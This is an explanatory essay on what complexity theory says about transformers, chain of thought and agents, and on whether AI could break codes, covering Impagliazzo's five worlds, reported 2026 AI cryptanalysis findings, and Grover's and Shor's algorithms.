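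Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, found that a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, performs exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens, whether the prompt asks about renewable energy or poses an algebra puzzle. They conclude that no language model can do a task that needs more computation than the model performs on its prompt. They think the same limit applies to any agent, meaning a program that uses a language model to carry out a task through a series of actions.

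There are proven limits on what one pass through a neural network can do. These limits don't extend to agents, because an agent makes many passes and can read what it wrote in earlier ones.

### What happens in one pass

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each vector with a weighted average of information from other tokens. A small network then processes each vector separately. After the top layer, the last vector determines the next token.

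A computer can process all the tokens in a layer at once, which makes it practical to train transformers on huge amounts of text. But each layer needs the output of the one below. A longer text therefore increases the work done in parallel, but not the number of layers in which one result can build on another.

Theorists describe this kind of computation with circuits. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of decision problems that circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and it can have any number of inputs. Constant depth means that the depth does not grow with the length of the input. The circuits must also be uniform, meaning that one simple program can draw the circuit for every input length. TC⁰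 includes the multiplication of long numbers.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the model stores each number using a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the number of tokens in the text. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20. The proof replaces each layer with a circuit. The hardest part is the averaging in attention, which circuits with majority gates can do in constant depth. Because the number of layers is fixed, the total depth is also fixed.

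Real models use the same precision, typically 16 or 32 bits, however long the text is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this restricts them further, to AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. No AC⁰ circuit can determine whether the number of 1s in a long string of bits is odd, so no single pass can do this for strings of every length.

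Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their theorem concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs. The theorem also doesn't cover models that read back their own output, as every chatbot does.

### A list of shuffles

It is hard to name a problem that is definitely beyond one pass. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that whether TC⁰ equals P was still an open question in August 2026. Claims that a particular problem in P lies outside TC⁰ therefore rest on an assumption.

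The usual example is a list of shuffles applied to a row of five cups, labeled A to E. The instruction 2 3 1 5 4 means that the cup in place 2 moves to place 1, the cup in place 3 moves to place 2, and so on.

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 2 3 1 5 4 | B C A E D |
| 5 1 2 3 4 | D B C A E |
| 1 3 2 5 4 | D C B E A |
| 4 1 5 2 3 | E D A C B |

The decision problem is whether a list of n instructions returns the cups to their original order, which this list does not. Each step is trivial but depends on the result of the one before, so following 1,024 instructions takes 1,024 steps.

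A parallel method is faster. It merges instructions in pairs, replacing each pair with a single instruction that has the same effect. The first two instructions become 4 2 3 1 5, and the last two become 5 1 4 3 2. Merging those gives 5 4 1 3 2, which turns A B C D E into E D A C B in one move. A computer can merge 1,024 instructions this way in 10 rounds, but the number of rounds still grows with log n, while the number of layers in a transformer is fixed.

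NC¹ is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with two-input gates and a depth proportional to log n. David Barrington proved in 1986 that the five-cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC¹. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, no single pass can solve it for every length of list. Most theorists believe that they are different, but nobody has proved it. (With four cups, the problem is in TC⁰.)

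### Writing out the steps

A model can write intermediate results before it answers, which is called chain of thought. In the cups example, it can write the order of the cups after each instruction, as in the table. Each pass then only has to find the latest order and the next instruction, and apply that instruction to the order. A longer list of instructions needs more passes but no more layers.

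Li and colleagues trained transformers on this task. Without intermediate steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote out the partial results did well. To test whether the partial results helped only by giving the models more to learn from, Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the same results without feeding them back in as text. Those models did not solve the task well, so the benefit came from being able to reuse the written steps.

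How much a model gains depends on how many steps it writes. Most of the results in the table below come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023). The second row includes a later improvement by Li and colleagues.

| Steps written before the answer | Problems the model can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
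| About n | Every problem that needs one pass through the input and a fixed amount of memory, such as the cups |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A few steps add nothing because the model could write so few different things in them. For example, 20 tokens that are each 0 or 1 can form only about a million sequences. A circuit can try them all in parallel and keep the one the model would have written.

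The last row needs a proof in both directions. Each pass takes polynomial time, so polynomially many passes do too, and the model cannot decide anything outside P. For the converse, the model has to imitate a Turing machine and its tape. It writes one token for each step of the machine, which records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To take the next step, the model does three things:

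1. It adds up all the moves so far to work out where on the tape the machine is.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the machine was in the same place.
3. It reads the symbol that the machine wrote there.

Attention can do this in a fixed number of layers, so one pass is enough for each step of the machine.

The proof assumes, among other idealisations, that attention divides its weight evenly among the best-matching tokens and ignores all the others. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a 2026 result that drops this assumption. It shows that a model with the usual kind of attention can imitate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited.

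A transformer that can write enough intermediate steps can compute anything an ordinary computer can, but NP-hard problems are no easier for it than for any other program. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that even a polynomial number of passes through a large model may require too much computation to be practical.

### Padding, looping and depth

Chain of thought is slow because the model has to write tokens one after another, so researchers have looked for ways to add computation without giving up parallelism. One is padding, or adding blank tokens to the prompt so that the model can do more work in parallel. Another is looping, or running the same layers several times before choosing a token.

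In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many blanks can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Blanks let a model reach the limit of one pass but not exceed it. If the model also loops about log n times, it can solve the cup problem. If the number of loops grows as a power of log n, it can solve everything in NC, the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve in time that grows as a power of log n. Most theorists expect NC to be smaller than P, so this looping is probably weaker than a polynomially long chain of thought.

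These results don't depend much on the details of the model. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that they hold for two main kinds of attention and for vectors of various lengths. The model's depth does matter, as does whether its precision grows with the input. The type of network also matters. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) considers models that combine attention with layers that update a running memory as they read. With padding, such a model can solve every problem in NC¹, including the cups problem, without extra layers or written steps.

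Even an ordinary transformer can handle long lists. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) showed that about 4 log₂ n + 5 layers are enough for a list of n shuffles, using a method much like merging in pairs. By that formula, 77 layers are enough for 262,144 (2¹⁸) shuffles, and some large models have 80. The theorem about TC⁰ rules out a single pass that works for every length, but a model that deep may never be given a list long enough for that to matter.

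They also trained networks on a version of the task with 60 of the 120 possible shuffles. To handle twice as many instructions with 95% accuracy, a network needed about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula. According to the line they fitted to the results, 24 layers are enough for about 310 instructions. Longer vectors helped far less. Doubling their length in a six-layer network let it handle only about seven more instructions.

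### Are long tasks beyond an agent?

Sikka and Sikka count operations rather than depth. A pass over N tokens takes about N²·d operations, where d is the length of the vector representing each token. Their theorem is that if a prompt contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, for some n smaller than N, a language model or an agent based on one will "unavoidably hallucinate". They cite the time hierarchy theorem in their proof, which implies that some problems a computer can solve in n³ steps cannot be solved in n² steps.

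The main mistake is to compare the computation a whole task requires with the computation done in a single pass. A model that multiplies two n × n matrices by writing out every product writes about n³ products, and each takes at least one pass, so the total computation grows at least as fast as n³. A polynomially long chain of thought is enough for every decision problem in P, including those that take n³ steps (see the table above).

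One pass has more than enough operations to multiply two matrices, which Sikka and Sikka give as an example of a task beyond it. Two 100 × 100 matrices contain 20,000 numbers, so N is at least 20,000 and N² is at least 400 million, while the school method needs only a million multiplications. One pass also has enough depth in principle, since matrix multiplication is in TC⁰.

Another example is listing every string of k tokens from a given set. With two tokens and k = 40, there are about 1.1 trillion strings, too many for anyone to write out. But Sikka and Sikka also include calculating how many there are, which takes only 40 doublings.

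An agent has other ways to get past the limit of one pass. It can write a short program to multiply the matrices and run it on an ordinary processor, where the program can take as many steps as it needs. It can also save results in a file and return to them later, so the task doesn't have to fit in one prompt.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, escape the limit. One of their reasons is that each pass still does the same limited amount of work, which is true but does not limit the total work across passes. Their better reason is that providers cap the number of tokens a model can write, and some tasks need far more steps than the cap allows. The cap is a limit on spending, though, and a model can often avoid it by calling a program. They also accept that several language models working together can do more than one model alone.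 Much the same is true of a single model that reads its own notes.

The limit does apply when a model has to answer in one pass, as when a user gives it a list of shuffles and demands an immediate yes or no. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no amount of training can make a model of fixed depth answer correctly for lists of every length. A few extra tokens do not help, as the second row of the table shows. A pass of 109 billion operations also cannot carry out a calculation that needs a trillion, although the model may have memorised the result.

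### The Tower of Hanoi

Sikka and Sikka also cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Apple gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and made each one gradually larger. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg to hold discs along the way. The player can move only one disc at a time and can never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

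The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and had to list every move. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, eventually to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at about 8 discs. Near that point the models began to write less before answering, although the main ones were allowed up to 64,000 tokens. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had fundamental limits in reasoning.

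Lawsen (2025) blames the design of the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so the answer's length soon becomes a problem. The table's last column uses a formula from the reply to show how often a model would finish without a mistake if it got one token in 10,000 wrong.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no mistakes |
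|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Less than 1 in 100 trillion |

With 13 discs or more, the answer does not fit into 64,000 tokens, so failures there are not evidence of poor reasoning. Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before that point, but attributes this to the models choosing to stop. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid too long an answer.

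Lawsen then asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Nearly all the answers were correct and took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though there were only a few trials. This shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out move by move, which is what Shojaee and colleagues had tested. The Tower of Hanoi is also a very common programming exercise, so a model may just remember the program.

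A second objection is that the models were marked wrong on river-crossing puzzles that cannot be solved. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of travellers. This does not explain all the failures on that puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed even with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, although it could make about 100 correct moves in a Tower of Hanoi with 10 discs. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of the river puzzle because it is rarer on the web.

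Neither puzzle tests the limits in complexity theory. Any solver needs exponentially many steps to write out an exponentially long answer, even when each move follows from a simple rule. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to what the models of December 2026 can do.

### What a network can do, what it learns and how often it succeeds

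A network can express a method if some setting of its weights would carry it out. The theorems about TC⁰ and chain of thought concern what a network can express, and they don't establish whether training would find those weights. Guerzhoy gives addition as an example of something a simpler model cannot express. A model whose input is only the last few words cannot add two long numbers, because some of the digits are missing from its input. A transformer's input can include all the digits, and addition is in TC⁰, so if a transformer adds badly, the likely cause is its training.

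A transformer may be able to solve a problem in one pass but not learn to do so in training. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that 32 layers are enough for a transformer to decide whether a route connects two points in any graph of up to 128 points, if the prompt includes about two million blank tokens. But *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) finds that training produces a general method only with the right data. It also cites experiments in which the task became harder for transformers to learn as the graphs grew.

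A model that has learned a method can still make mistakes when it applies the method thousands of times, as the last column of the Tower of Hanoi table illustrates. To have a 99% chance of solving the puzzle with 10 discs, a model can get only about one token in a million wrong.

The formula assumes that the model never notices a mistake. An agent can do better if it has a program that checks each move. With one wrong token in 10,000, about one move in 1,000 is wrong. If the program catches every wrong move and the model tries again, the 15-disc puzzle takes only about 33 extra moves. This works only if someone can write the checking program, which is easy for the Tower of Hanoi but much harder for a task such as a market report, where a wrong assumption on the first day may go unnoticed for weeks.

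## Could a superintelligence break any code, and what would P = NP change?

People also make the opposite mistake of overestimating what complexity theory implies machines can do. A common example is the belief that a sufficiently intelligent AI could break any code.

At least one code, the one-time pad described above, is unbreakable. Its random key is as long as the message. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts the letters QXMPT. For every possible five-letter message, exactly one key turns that message into QXMPT, and all the keys were equally likely. The eavesdropper therefore learns only the length of the message, and even a superintelligence could not learn more from those letters.

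The one-time pad is inconvenient because the two sides must share a key as long as all the messages they will ever send. Nearly all real encryption uses a short key, often 128 or 256 bits, for messages of any length. Usually only one such key turns the intercepted text into something readable, so an attacker with unlimited time could find it by trying them all. These codes are safe only if the attacker's computation takes too long.

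### One-way functions

Codes with short keys need a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. University of Amsterdam lecture slides give the standard definition, in which a polynomial-time algorithm that may flip coins receives y = f(x) for a random n-bit string x. It succeeds if it finds any string that f turns into y. For f to be one-way, every such algorithm's probability of success must eventually fall below 1/n, 1/n² and every other fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

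The best-known candidate is multiplication. A computer multiplies two random 309-digit primes in microseconds, but no published method can recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

If one-way functions exist, a key of n bits can protect a message of n², n³ or any other fixed power of n bits. No fast algorithm could then guess even one bit of a random message noticeably better than a coin flip.

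*Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*, a set of lecture notes (Andrews, 2011), explains why one-way functions cannot exist if P = NP. Whether some x gives f(x) = y is an NP question, because x is the certificate. A fast algorithm for NP problems could therefore find x one bit at a time, just as the box found a satisfying assignment with five questions.

Nobody has proved the converse, that P ≠ NP implies that one-way functions exist. If P ≠ NP, every fast algorithm for 3-SAT fails on some formulas, but it might fail on only one in a billion. A bank that generates keys at random needs nearly all of them to be hard to break. If a thief could break 1% of the keys, a bank with ten million customers would have 100,000 exposed accounts.

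A code based on an NP-complete problem can still be easy to break. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a code based on the NP-complete problem of finding a subset of numbers that adds up to a given total. The owner of the key started with a list for which the problem is easy and disguised it by multiplication. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time method of breaking the code despite the disguise. His method worked because the code produced easy instances of the problem, which is still NP-complete in general.

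A code also needs hard instances whose solutions somebody already knows. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *The Researcher Who Explores Computation by Conjuring New Worlds* (2024), Russell Impagliazzo calls these puzzles. He reserves "problems" for cases where even the person asking may not know the answer. A password check is a puzzle in this sense, since the computer must recognise the right answer.

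### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo's 1995 paper *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* describes five worlds we could be living in, depending on which kinds of hardness exist. He illustrates them with a story about the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, who is supposed to have embarrassed his teacher by instantly adding the numbers from 1 to 100. The teacher, whom Impagliazzo names Grouse, wants revenge, so he needs a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose solution Grouse can then show the class.

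| World | What is true there | What a very capable agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Solve any problem whose solutions it can check quickly, and break every code with a short key |
| Heuristica | NP problems have hard instances, but these are hard to find | Solve nearly every instance it meets, and break the same codes |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to find, but one-way functions don't exist | Break the same codes, but fail at many ordinary problems |
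| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography doesn't | Keep secrets with partners who already share a key with it, but not set up a key with a stranger over an open line |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Exchange secrets with strangers while everyone listens, but not read other people's |

In Pessiland, Grouse can pose problems that neither Gauss nor Grouse can solve. In Cryptomania, Grouse can speak openly in class and still arrange for every pupil except Gauss to know the answer.

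Heuristica looks almost as good as Algorithmica, but Impagliazzo points out that the time needed to solve a problem there may depend on how long it took to think up. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem takes one minute to think up, it takes two to solve. The second then took three minutes to think up and takes six to solve, and the third took nine and takes 18. At this rate, the first 13 problems take three years.

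Learning is easier in the worlds without secure codes. Even in Pessiland, a program could usually learn to imitate an unknown program from its inputs and outputs. In Minicrypt and Cryptomania, it could not always do so, because some of the unknown programs would be ciphers.

Nobody knows which of Impagliazzo's five worlds we live in. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) notes that people have repeatedly trusted ciphers that someone later broke. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that most computer scientists would choose Cryptomania or Minicrypt. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was the closest to reality, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best" because every system then believed secure depended on factoring or a few similar problems.

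Impagliazzo assumes that if a fast algorithm exists, the inhabitants of his worlds know it. In reality, we might live in Algorithmica for centuries without noticing. A superintelligence could not change which world we live in, but it might discover that we had guessed the wrong one.

### Trying every key, or finding a better method

A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that tried 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 10¹³ years to try them all, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. No plausible increase in speed would make this attack practical.

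But this calculation covers only one method of attack, and nobody has proved that there is no better way to break the ciphers in use. People trust these ciphers because many experts have tried and failed to break them. A more intelligent attacker would look for a better algorithm instead of trying keys faster.

AI has already done this. HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had improved the best attack on HAWK in 60 hours of work, effectively halving the strength of its keys. This is much worse than halving the time needed to break a key, because a 128-bit key at half strength takes only 2⁶⁴ steps to break, or 18 seconds at the speed above. HAWK's designers later withdrew it, according to *Leading cryptography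 researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (The Block, 2026).

### What the laboratories found in late 2026

In November and December 2026, real findings and rumours about AI and cryptography came out almost together.

| Claim | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A quantum algorithm is faster on very large versions of some lattice problems | Published; no threat to keys in use |
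| A factoring method has a better proven running time | Published; no practical attack on RSA |
| Some of the cryptography that protects the internet has weaknesses | Confirmed by OpenAI and Anthropic; details secret |
| A laboratory can factor numbers in polynomial time | Rumour |
| Someone has proved that ordinary computers can match quantum ones (P = BQP) | Rumour; OpenAI denied it |

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The security of two US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depends on lattice problems that researchers expect to be hard even for quantum computers. Both standards use "structured" lattices, whose repeating patterns keep the keys small.

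One paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, but its advantage appears only at sizes far beyond those in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers, estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the two standards, as IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports. The algorithm gains its advantage as the blocks that make up the lattice get larger, whereas the standards add more blocks of the same size.

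The release matters little to anyone choosing a key today, and one technology executive called it a "nothingburger", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). But Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, and the review group expects improved versions of the attack soon. The other three papers raised Anthropic's confidence in lattices without the extra structure. An AI's failure to break a system is also useful evidence if the company reports it, and the review group has asked laboratories to disclose which systems resisted attack and how hard they tried to break them.

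**Factoring.** Google's result of 25 November, described above, improves only a mathematical guarantee, and the rumour of a polynomial-time method was still unconfirmed on 5 December. Even if the rumour were true, RSA might be safe for a while. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* (2026) calculates the running time of a hypothetical algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps on an n-bit number. For a standard 2,048-bit key, that is about 1.3 × 10³³ steps, which would take 41 million years at 10¹⁸ steps a second.

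In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said that the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and pose no immediate threat to the public. This suggests that the weaknesses are in older public-key systems, but the companies did not name any and are not publishing their methods. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, several years early.

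Outsiders therefore can't tell how much faster the new attacks are, or whether anyone could run them. According to a timeline in the newsletter thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve standard. Their decision doesn't show where the weaknesses are, because a large quantum computer would break P-256 anyway.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA and two other government bodies said in a joint statement, quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The main reason to hurry is that spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the code, so a medical record that must stay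 private for 30 years needs a code that will stay secure for that long.

Replacing codes is slow. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, US federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to replace the codes used for agreeing on keys in their most important systems, and until 2035 to replace everything else. The review group recommends combining two codes that depend on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and designing systems so that their owners can replace a broken code quickly.

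These findings show that AI models can find weaknesses that human experts had missed for years, and a stronger model may find more. They don't show that a sufficiently intelligent system could break any code, because it can find a fast attack only if one exists. Some codes may have none, although nobody can yet prove this for any code with a short key.

### Would P = NP mean superintelligence?

If P = NP, anyone can already write a polynomial-time program that finds satisfying assignments. Leonid Levin, who discovered NP-completeness independently of Cook, described the method in 1973.

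1. List every possible program, and run them all at once by switching between them.
2. Give each program of length L bits one step in every 4^L. (There are 2^L programs of that length, so together they get one step in every 2^L, and the shares of all lengths add up to 1.)
3. Whenever a program prints something, check whether it is a satisfying assignment. If it is, stop.

Suppose some 10-bit program always finds an assignment, if one exists, in n³ steps. That program gets about one step in every million, since 4¹⁰ is 1,048,576. Levin's search therefore takes at most about a million times as long as the program, plus the time for checking. The factor of a million does not grow with n, so the search is polynomial too. The same holds for any program, including one that nobody has discovered.

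That factor makes the search impractical, because a realistic program would be much longer than 10 bits. If the shortest fast program has 1,000 bits, about the size of 125 letters of text, the factor is 4¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 603 digits. Better versions of the search reduce the factor, but not enough to be useful. The search also runs for ever on a formula with no satisfying assignment, unless someone can work out when it is safe to stop.

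A proof of P = NP could therefore change little in practice. It might be non-constructive, showing that a fast program exists without identifying it. We would then know that Levin's search runs in polynomial time but still be unable to use it. Or the proof might give an explicit algorithm that is polynomial but too slow to run, such as one that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps. Knodel (2026) similarly argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that even if P = NP, the effect on cryptography would depend on how efficiently people could solve the problems.

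Now suppose that the algorithm were fast in practice, taking something like n² steps. The effects would be enormous.

If P = NP, a computer could find proofs. Whether a statement has a Lean proof of at most a million symbols is an NP question, because Lean can check the proof. Impagliazzo expected that computers in Algorithmica, his name for a world where P = NP, would find a proof of any theorem in roughly the time it takes to write one out. Coming up with the idea for a proof would no longer be hard, but a theorem whose shortest proof has 10³⁰ symbols would still be out of reach.

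If P = NP, a computer could also find the smallest model that fits a set of data. Deciding whether some circuit with at most 1,000 gates gives the right answer on every example is an NP problem too, and the computer could repeat the question with lower limits until it found the smallest circuit. Such a model often makes good predictions on new examples, because a small circuit has little room to memorise the examples it was fitted to. The obstacle in the Ingenia theorem would also disappear, because the theorem assumes that NP problems are hard.

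A fast algorithm for NP problems would automate chip design in two stages. The first stage is to check that a circuit meets its specification on every input. This is a coNP problem, because one wrong output proves that a circuit is faulty, and the algorithm would solve coNP problems too. Once that check is fast, finding the smallest correct circuit becomes an NP problem, which the algorithm would also solve.

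With all this, Impagliazzo wrote, computers would become as capable as science fiction depicts them. But the algorithm would lack several things a superintelligence needs.

A fast algorithm for NP problems would have no goals, so someone would have to specify what counts as a solution, in a form that a computer can check quickly. This is easy for a proof or a circuit, but nobody can write such a test for running a company or negotiating a treaty. A user could instead ask for the smallest program that imitates the best human negotiators, but there is no particular reason to expect that program to negotiate better than they do.

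The algorithm would also have only the data it was given. Suppose the first three measurements in an experiment are 2, 4 and 8. Doubling fits them and predicts 16 next. The formula n² − n + 2 also fits them and predicts 14. An algorithm that finds the smallest model will choose one of these, but only a fourth measurement shows which is right. The algorithm would not replace experiments either. It could find the molecule that works best in a computer simulation of the body, but the drug would still fail if the simulation were wrong.

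A practical algorithm for NP problems would be extremely useful for building a superintelligence, but it would not itself be a superintelligence. A superintelligence also would not need such an algorithm to outperform people, since people don't have one either.

### Optiland

In 1995 Impagliazzo suggested that if P = NP, a computer might learn to recognise grammatical English from examples, with no built-in knowledge of grammar. Language models now do this and much more, but their success doesn't show that P = NP or make the question irrelevant.

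In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow uses the name "Optiland" for the situation AI seems to be producing, in which we get most of the benefits of P = NP while our codes remain unbreakable. In Optiland, computers translate languages, predict the shapes of proteins and plan delivery routes well enough for most purposes, but nobody can read other people's bank transactions.

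The two halves of Optiland are compatible because they concern different instances. Sentences, proteins and road maps have structure that a program can learn or exploit, and an imperfect answer is usually good enough. Code designers choose keys at random to avoid such structure, and a key that is 99% right is normally useless. Optiland therefore fits inside Cryptomania, one of Impagliazzo's five worlds, where some instances are deliberately made hard even though many of the instances people care about aren't hard.

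AI's success with the first kind of instance is weak evidence about whether P = NP, because it is consistent with either answer. Success against codes would be better evidence, depending on which codes AI broke. A fast factoring algorithm would break RSA without showing that P = NP, because factoring is probably not NP-complete. If AI broke every public-key system but not other ciphers, we would seem to be in Minicrypt. Only breaking all codes with short keys would suggest that we are in one of the first three worlds, and even then P and NP could differ.

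Fortnow returned to the subject after the autumn's results, in a post called "Another Step Towards Optiland" on 4 November 2026 (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026). It opens with a joke from 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, including P versus NP. In the usual version, anyone who proves P = NP wins all seven million dollars, because the algorithm can find the other proofs.

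AI has started to do this without the algorithm. In November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Fortnow had thought in June that such results were a long way off. He saw a huge gap between the problems AI had solved and the Clay problems, and complained that he could not get an AI to write a complete Lean proof of even trivial facts about P, let alone the PCP theorem. OpenAI's October release included a Lean proof of the PCP theorem.

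Fortnow also predicted in June that neither people nor machines would settle P versus NP in his lifetime. That prediction still stands, but two of the reasons he gave for it have weakened. His other main reason was that a proof that P ≠ NP would have to rule out every possible algorithm, however strange. He imagines, for example, one that tests a network for large groups of mutual friends by comparing two numbers calculated from the whole network, without searching for a group. That algorithm doesn't work, but the proof would have to exclude it too.

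### Do quantum computers try all the answers at once?

According to a popular description, a quantum computer solves hard problems by trying every answer at once. Semafor's *Cryptography must prepare for quantum computing, Google warns* says that such a machine could in theory do "instantly" what would take an ordinary computer trillions of years.

A hundred quantum bits can be in a combination, or superposition, of all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments to a formula's 100 variables. One run of a checking program then marks the satisfying assignments among them. But reading the result reveals just one assignment, chosen at random. If only one assignment works, the chance of seeing it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, the same as for a blind guess.

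To do better, the computer has to raise the probability of the right answer before anyone looks. Each possible answer has an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability of seeing that answer. Amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel out. A quantum algorithm makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, which requires more than putting all the answers into the machine.

**Grover's algorithm.** In 1996 Lov Grover found a way to do this for any search. If there are four possible answers and one is right, each starts with amplitude 1/2, which gives it a 1/4 probability of being measured.

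1. Run the checking program so that it reverses the sign of the right answer. The amplitudes are now −1/2 for the right answer and 1/2 for the other three, and their average is 1/4.
2. Reflect every amplitude about the average, so that one that was 1/4 above it ends up 1/4 below. The wrong answers go from 1/2 to 0, and the right answer goes from −1/2 to 1.

The computer now shows the right answer with certainty after a single check. With more candidates, it has to repeat the two steps. For N candidates it needs about 0.8 × √N rounds, while an ordinary search needs about N/2 checks on average.

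A square root is a large saving, but the square root of an exponential is still exponential. Trying every assignment of n variables falls from 2ⁿ steps to about 2^(n/2). For a 3-SAT formula with 100 variables, Grover's method needs about 9 × 10¹⁴ rounds. The best ordinary algorithm known before October 2026 needs only about 4 × 10¹¹ steps, because it uses the structure of the formula. (A quantum computer can combine Grover's idea with such algorithms, but the running time remains exponential.)

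For a 128-bit key, Grover's method takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ rounds. At a billion rounds a second, a rate far beyond any existing quantum computer, the search would take about 460 years. Extra machines help little, since a million of them would finish only a thousand times sooner. Doubling the key to 256 bits makes the search hopeless again.

A superintelligence could not improve Grover's method much. In the 1990s, Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved that a quantum algorithm that can only test candidates cannot beat Grover's method by more than a constant factor. A much faster algorithm would have to exploit something about the particular problem.

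**Shor's algorithm.** In 1994 Peter Shor found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for factoring, which exploits a repeating pattern in remainders. For example, dividing successive powers of 2 by 21 leaves remainders of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, and then 1 again, so the pattern repeats every six steps. Therefore 21 divides 2⁶ − 1, which is (2³ − 1) × (2³ + 1), or 7 × 9. The number 21 shares the factor 7 with 7 and the factor 3 with 9, and 7 × 3 = 21.

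Everything here is easy for an ordinary computer except finding the length of the pattern, which can be a number with hundreds of digits when factoring a 617-digit number. A quantum computer prepares a superposition of many powers, computes all the remainders, and then applies a quantum version of the Fourier transform. Results that don't fit the pattern nearly cancel, and the ones that remain reveal its length. If the length is odd or the factors are trivial, the computer starts again with a number other than 2.

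Shor's method also breaks elliptic-curve codes, which have a similar repeating pattern. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) explains that this is why the internet is moving to lattice-based codes, even though they require sending more data. Agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes with a common version of ML-KEM, a lattice method, and 64 bytes with a modern elliptic curve.

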